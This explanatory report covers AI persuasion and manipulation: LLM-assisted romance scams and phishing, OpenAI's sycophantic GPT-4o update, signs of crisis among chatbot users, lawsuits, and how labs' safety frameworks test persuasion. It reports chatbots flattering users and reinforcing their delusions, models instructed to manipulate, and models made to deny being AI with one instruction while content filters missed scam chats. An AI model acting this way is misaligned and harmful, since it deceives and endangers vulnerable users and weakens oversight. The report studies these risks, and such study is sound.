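*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happens when people ask a chatbot to help them choose a book. It argues that companies have growing reasons to build commercial influence into conversations with AI. A company that learns to steer what people buy could use similar methods to steer their political choices, although it would face far worse consequences if caught.

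Nobody has measured how much chatbots' answers change the votes of people who consult them on their own initiative. Comparing people who ask with people who don't wouldn't isolate the effect of the answers, because undecided voters are more likely to ask and more likely to change their minds. Researchers could recruit people who already plan to consult a chatbot about an election, randomly give them assistants that differ in how they answer, and ask afterwards how they voted. A difference between the groups would have to come from the answers. To avoid changing the result of a real election, the researchers could compare assistants that decline to recommend candidates with the commercial ones people would have used anyway.

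## Harm to individuals that average effects hide

A small average effect is reassuring about elections, which depend on totals, but much less so about fraud or mental health crises, where severe harm can fall on a few people.

Suppose that long conversations with a chatbot push one user in 100,000 into a serious crisis that they would otherwise have avoided. Among a billion users, that would be 10,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Even a group as large as the 76,977 participants in the 2025 British persuasion experiments would have only about an even chance of including one person who was affected this way. If everyone affected moved the full 100 points on an opinion scale, the average would change by 0.001 points, which no survey could detect.

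The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If the chatbot also talked one user in 50,000 out of a crisis, it would help 20,000 people, and the average would still look like zero. A chatbot with an average effect near zero may therefore still harm many users, but the number harmed doesn't establish that it does more harm than good.

### Romance scams

Fraudsters try to spend their time on people who are easy to persuade, so they don't need to be able to persuade the average person. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims. The workers pose as a friend or romantic partner for weeks, then steer the target towards a fake investment. Early on, they ask about the person's job, family and investments. They drop people who have little money,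 reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, and concentrate on those who seem lonely and trusting. The average effect in a survey experiment includes the people a scammer would have dropped.

In one scam operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff found victims and built up their trust. The rest included the managers who took the victims' money and the people who laundered it. All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, polish them and draft replies, but none described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than a model.

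The researchers then tested whether a model could do the trust-building. Twenty-two volunteers from a university community and its networks agreed to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought both partners were human, but one was an AI that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 per cent of volunteers and the human partners with 18 per cent. Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI, and most sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

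With 22 people, those percentages mean that about ten installed the app when the AI asked and four when the human asked. How likely a difference this large is to arise by chance depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the probability is about 3 per cent. If none of them did, it is about 18 per cent. The result for trust is statistically clearer.

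The comparison had other weaknesses. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some volunteers may simply have preferred one app. Installing an app during a university study also feels safer than sending savings to a stranger. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a model can keep up a friendly false identity for a week, but weak evidence that it would take more money from victims than a professional scammer.

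People still did much of the work. The researchers found the volunteers, who had already agreed to talk, and wrote the AI's life story and its agenda for each day. Their software summarized past chats, added typing errors and delays, and prompted the AI to restart a conversation that had gone quiet. The AI didn't have to plan a week-long deception by itself. Insiders said that in the real scams, senior staff always handle the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling that stage even if AI takes over the earlier ones.

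Existing safeguards offered little protection. One sentence in the instructions was enough to make the models deny being AI, and three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations. The messages were mostly kind and supportive, so a filter that checks for threats or illegal requests would miss them.

### Phishing emails

Phishing needs far less conversation. The attacker sends a message that appears to come from someone trustworthy and tries to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person.

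*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four kinds of email in an experiment with 101 people.

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a person able to correct its work | 56% |

The human corrections added almost nothing, so a person had very little left to do before the email went out. But with only about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 points between AI and experts. After a click, a thief also still has to get a password or payment and use it.

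Personal details seem to help more in phishing than in politics, where tailoring a message to facts about the reader added little. About 40 per cent of people who received the AI's emails said that personalization made them trust the message more, compared with about 20 per cent for the experts' emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), in which people rated AI-written emails based on public social media posts, also found that more personalized emails aroused less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49). These are ratings, which can be a poor guide to what people do. But the difference from politics is plausible, because a phishing email doesn't have to make a good case for a policy. It only has to look as if the sender had a reason to write, and a correct detail about the recipient's work may be enough for that.

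### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Fraud is deliberate, but a chatbot can also harm its users when nobody means it to.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

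OpenAI thinks the problem came from several changes that together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which trained the model directly on human approval.

OpenAI's tests before the release relied heavily on averages. The new version did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. User ratings are a poor way to catch this kind of harm, because someone in a manic episode may give a high rating to a chatbot that endorses a reckless plan. Even if that person complained, one low rating would barely change an average that included thousands of ratings from people who had enjoyed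 the chatbot's compliments.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. Nobody knows how many people the update harmed in the few days it was available.

### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column of the table multiplies those rates by 900 million, the number of users four months later.

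| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number among 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

These figures would include someone who was already ill, asked ChatGPT for help and got good advice, so they aren't a count of the people it has harmed. The groups also overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice.

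False alarms are another problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The system flags 0.07 per cent of users, or 7 in every 10,000. If it wrongly flagged 4 healthy users in every 10,000, more than half of its flags would be false alarms. The system could also miss people who hide their distress.

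OpenAI published the estimates along with an update to GPT-5 that it said responded better to people in distress. Clinicians compared the updated model's responses in difficult conversations with GPT-4o's and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones. They agreed on only 71 to 77 per cent of judgements, so the measured quality depends partly on who is judging. Still, the improvement suggests that developers can reduce this kind of harm through training without making the model less capable.

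### Reinforcing what someone already believes

In many of the reported cases of delusion, the person introduced the belief and the chatbot allegedly agreed with it. A model could be very good at agreeing with users' beliefs and still score zero in a persuasion experiment, because it never argued for a different view.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In a lawsuit over the deaths, his family alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions in the weeks before. Fortune (2025) described the case brought by her estate as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports another suit, in which a man with bipolar disorder says that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them.

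Reinforcement can still change what people do. A man who half believes that his neighbours are spying on him may do nothing until a source he trusts tells him he is right. Friends might have doubted him or changed the subject, but a chatbot is available all night and will keep discussing it. No operator has to choose a target or a message, so catching propagandists wouldn't prevent this harm. The remedy has to come from how the developer trains the model and what it does when a conversation goes wrong.

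The two kinds of influence can be hard to separate. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his family's suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas unprompted. If so, ChatGPT supplied some of the beliefs as well as reinforcing them, though that doesn't mean anyone intended it to. The conversations took place months after the improvements OpenAI announced in October 2025.

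### The lawsuits in late 2026

After Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide, his parents brought the first suit of this kind against OpenAI in August 2025. A judge had already allowed most of a similar case to proceed against Character.AI, which offers chatbots with personalities (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several such cases (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

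A California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding in February, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. By December there were 33. The families suing argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because its design favours emotional intimacy over safety. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability rules.

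In October, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. They mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent. Because these suits are partly about what OpenAI told the public, they may depend less on proving what caused a particular death.

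None of this yet establishes that a chatbot caused a death. A settlement doesn't decide the facts. A federal judge let a suit over Soelberg's suicide continue in April 2026, but the ruling was about whether the suit should wait for the state case about his mother's death (Daily Journal, 2026).

### Could these people have been ill anyway?

OpenAI raises the main sceptical objections in its defence in the Raine case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that Raine told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement on the cases, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances.

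Vulnerable people may use chatbots more because they are vulnerable. Someone who is becoming isolated or psychotic may stop talking to friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot instead. Heavy use would then be a symptom, although it could also make the illness worse. Chatbot use and harm can also coincide by chance. More than a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT each week, so many people who become psychotic or die by suicide would have used it recently even if it had no effect on them. Lawyers and journalists also hear about people who came to harm after using a chatbot, but rarely about those who recovered.

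These are good reasons not to estimate the number of victims from lawsuits, but weaker reasons to think the number is zero. A person who has been at risk for years can still die because of something that happened in their last month, and a chatbot that recommends a helpline a hundred times can still do harm in its other messages. The chat records show what each side wrote, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

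Randomised trials could answer that question, but ordinary ones are too small. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned the kind of chatbot, such as text or voice, and the kind of conversation. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

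Even a perfect trial of that size would provide little evidence about psychosis. If 0.07 per cent of its participants showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would be fewer than one person on average. A trial would need roughly 34,000 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of that rate.

Developers could run a study that large. OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT by giving them to different users, and it estimates how many users show signs of crisis. If it randomly assigned a million people to each of two acceptable versions and compared those signs, it could learn whether the more agreeable version makes crises more common. The measure would be imperfect because a warmer chatbot might lead people to reveal distress they would otherwise have hidden. Comparing hospital admissions, with users' consent, would avoid that problem but be much harder to arrange.

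### Which of these harms need an autonomous agent?

A model doesn't have to be an agent to make users dependent on it or reinforce their delusions. The user starts the conversation, comes back the next day and decides what to do about the answers. Of the four routes by which persuasion could do harm without autonomy, this one requires the least from the model.

Fraud is more mixed:

| Part of the fraud | What the model needs to do | Autonomy needed |
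|---|---|---|
| Writing a phishing email | Use facts about the target to write a believable message | Very little |
| Building trust in a romance scam | Stay in character for days or weeks | Some, though simple software can supply the memory and timing |
| Taking the victim's money | Handle resistance, run a fake investment site and launder the proceeds | A lot, unless people do it |

Better agents could therefore make fraud worse by replacing the managers and money launderers as well as the people who chat with victims. Police would then have fewer people to arrest and no compound to raid. The attorneys general warn that agents might commit computer crimes against their users' wishes, a separate danger that does require autonomy.

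A chatbot that reinforces delusions probably harms more people when more vulnerable people use it, when they use it for longer, and when its training rewards it for agreeing with them. Being able to finish a longer software project wouldn't by itself make it much more dangerous.

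## Whether persuasion should be treated as a dangerous capability

Companies that build the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities they consider dangerous enough to test for and what they will do if a model has them. Listing an ability can delay a model's release until the company has added safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list five months later.

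### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded the risk in each from low to critical, so persuasion and autonomy had the same standing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The framework says persuasion doesn't meet them, citing its definition of severe harm, but it doesn't go through the criteria one by one. The last column of the table applies each criterion to the evidence on persuasion, and the reasoning there isn't OpenAI's.

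| Criterion | What it requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the ability to severe harm | There are several proposed paths, such as misleading officials |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Changes of opinion are measurable, but they are a poor guide to severe harm |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possible, but no experiment has shown anything close |
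| Net new | Harm that was impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Propaganda is old, but cheap one-to-one conversation is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nothing feasible can prevent | Most changes of opinion fade, though a vote or a payment is hard to undo |

Persuasion fits the last criterion least well. If chatbots pushed thousands of users into a serious crisis, that could be severe enough to count, but the harm would build up gradually and the developer could retrain the model.

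OpenAI now deals with persuasion in other ways. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and says it supports technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from. Tracing content could help with faked videos, but it would do much less about persuasion by a chatbot that everyone knows is a chatbot.

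OpenAI's new framework also split up autonomy. AI self-improvement is still a tracked category, while long-range autonomy became a "research category", for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. Persuasion is neither a tracked category nor a research category, though the definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it. The framework therefore covers persuasion only as part of what an autonomous agent might do, which is nearly the opposite of Altman's 2023 concern.

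Some critics objected to the removal, according to Fortune (2025). Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, said that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. That seems reasonable for the persuasion seen so far, but less so for a model that could sway the people who check it, because those people are supposed to be one of the safeguards. OpenAI says the framework is meant to help it prepare in advance, so the weak effects of today's models aren't enough reason to stop watching for stronger effects.

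### Google DeepMind and the European Union

Google DeepMind announced its threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this is likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model, Google would need safeguards, a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and approval from an internal body.

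The threshold is not numerical. A model that moves policy opinions by 13 points clearly changes beliefs, but someone would still have to judge whether that is likely to result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially.

Google and OpenAI disagree less than their lists suggest. Google recommends the same protection against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but less than for one that greatly speeds up AI research. It argues that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself, so very costly security isn't justified. OpenAI's last criterion covers much the same considerations, but they can keep a risk off its list altogether, whereas Google treats them as a reason for moderate security.

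Google has kept testing for manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four main areas of risk. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a full assessment of manipulation, with some tests run by outsiders. That report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation.

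The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, lists cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation as the four risks that developers must always assess. Harmful manipulation means deliberately distorting what people believe or do, whether it targets large numbers of people or a few important decision-makers. A survey experiment on the general public provides little evidence about the second group, because its average result wouldn't show whether a model could mislead a particular minister.

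Under the template, companies assess these risks before putting a model on the market, and usually every six months for their most capable models. But METR notes that the code doesn't define the levels of risk, so each company can set its own. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in 2025. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess, for the EU, a risk that it had removed from its own framework a few months earlier.

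Anthropic took a third position in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognized that highly persuasive models could be risky, but said this capability wasn't yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

### How developers test persuasion

Google's tests use real people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model explicitly told to manipulate them, some talked to a model without those instructions, and others used no AI. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs and some of their choices, such as how they invested in a simulation or which dietary supplements they preferred.

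The model was least effective on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another. A single persuasion score could therefore be misleading, because a model that fails to change minds about supplements might still do well at selling bad investments.

A model that manipulates people only when told to is mainly dangerous if its operator is dishonest, but one that does so unprompted could harm anyone who uses it. The researchers counted manipulative tactics separately and found that the model used them most when explicitly instructed to. King cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

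Such studies are slow and expensive, and developers release models often. One shortcut is to ask people how persuasive a message seems, but the higher-rated message can change fewer minds. When raters compare a model's arguments with human ones, the score can hardly rise further once they prefer the model's nearly every time, even if later models are much more persuasive.

Another shortcut is to replace the persuadee with a second model. In MakeMePay, a test that OpenAI used before it dropped the category, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model. This is quick and puts no one at risk, but the simulated victim has no real money to lose and reads every message in full. It may give in because its training made it agreeable, or refuse because it has learned to recognize scams. The result can overstate or understate the danger to people. Developers could check a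 simulation by testing several models on both people and simulated persuadees and comparing how the models rank in each case. They would have to repeat the check as models changed.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) accepts changes in either "human or model opinions" as evidence. It assessed 18 models and put most of them in its "yellow zone" for persuasion and manipulation, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. None reached that zone for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The lab set the threshold separately for each risk, so the zones aren't comparable and the results don't show that persuasion becomes dangerous first. The lab also treats a significant shift in opinion as a sign of both persuasion and manipulation, so a model would seem more dangerous if it used accurate facts to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory.

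### Labels, disclosures and warnings

Developers and regulators can also try to make people harder to persuade. The table shows results from three recent trials in which people read a short message before talking to a persuasive chatbot.

| What people read | Participants in the trial | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| A label saying that the content is AI-generated | 1,500 British adults | None detectable |
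| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | The same trial | About half |
| A warning that AI can be prompted to persuade | 3,208 Americans | 48% |
| A message that ChatGPT is biased against their party | 2,144 Americans | 28% |

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports the first two results. The researchers ran the trial in the last week of July 2026, just before an EU rule began requiring chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Participants discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to argue from facts and hide its aim. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. The trial could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

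Of the people who saw the label, 98 per cent remembered it, but it gave them little new information, because at least 98 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to a chatbot. The trial therefore doesn't show how a label affects people who believe they are talking to a human. The AI's apparent identity made no measurable difference in conversations about conspiracy theories. But a romance scam depends on the victim believing that the partner is human, so a label that the scammer couldn't remove might matter a great deal.

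People who received the fuller disclosure learned which side the chatbot would take, what method it would use and that it had instructions to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't leave early. Outside a study, many people might not start the conversation, which would further reduce the chatbot's influence.

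"About half" may understate the benefit of the disclosure. The trial had no control group that discussed a neutral topic, so some of the change could be ordinary drift. If drift accounted for 2 points in each group, the disclosure would have cut the chatbot's own effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by 59 per cent.

A vaguer message may work too. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a one-paragraph "lesson" about how language models can sound confident, how people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and how they may emphasize one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some of them also learned which side it would take, but this made no detectable difference.

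If that result holds up, it is useful, because anyone can give a general warning, whereas an operator with something to hide won't reveal its chatbot's instructions. However, the 48 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. The warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points, and people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which works out to a reduction of only about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, and people moved much further on some topics than on others.

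Neither trial shows whether the protection lasts. People who see the same notice before every conversation may soon stop reading it, as many do with cookie banners.

### Do warnings also protect people from the truth?

A chatbot that can spread a false story can also correct one, so measures that make it less persuasive may do harm as well as good. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this. The study's chatbot was instructed to be truthful and argued against beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34.4 per cent of people gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who received the strongest warning that the chatbot was biased.

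The warning also made people slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general and less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions. But it was much closer to a political attack than to a neutral disclosure. It said that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and showed Altman with a politician from that party. The trial is therefore better evidence of what politicians could achieve by attacking chatbots than of the downsides of an honest notice.

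Honest notices may do less damage. In *Just the facts*, the AI still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when people knew it was trying to change their minds. Orchinik and Rand found no detectable loss of trust in AI (a change of −0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range from −2.4 to 0.7). But they tested only political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they say warnings may work differently when the dispute is about facts. Nobody has yet shown that a general warning protects people from false claims more than from true ones. Telling a model to use only accurate arguments has done better in this respect, greatly weakening the case for conspiracy theories while hardly affecting the case against them.

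Disclosure also puts honest persuaders at a disadvantage. In the British trial, people who learned the chatbot's aim considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction, while a swindler would avoid it by disclosing nothing. The researchers therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A company that hosts a chatbot can check the operator's instructions, but not those given to an open model running on someone else's computer.

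Restricting political uses, as OpenAI does, has a similar drawback. It stops both small and large campaign groups that follow the rules, but does little about a propagandist who uses another model.

These objections are much weaker against testing. Measuring how persuasive a model is doesn't stop it from recommending a vaccine or correcting a mistake about tax. The better argument against strict thresholds is that persuasive models are already widely available. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o, so holding back one company's newest model might achieve little. Google's framework lets the company consider what other public models can already do.

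That argument would fail if a new model were suddenly far more persuasive than the others, for example if it changed people's firmly held beliefs or regularly convinced reviewers to approve bad work. Only a developer that tests models before release could catch this in time. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but its framework no longer commits it to measuring this before each major release.
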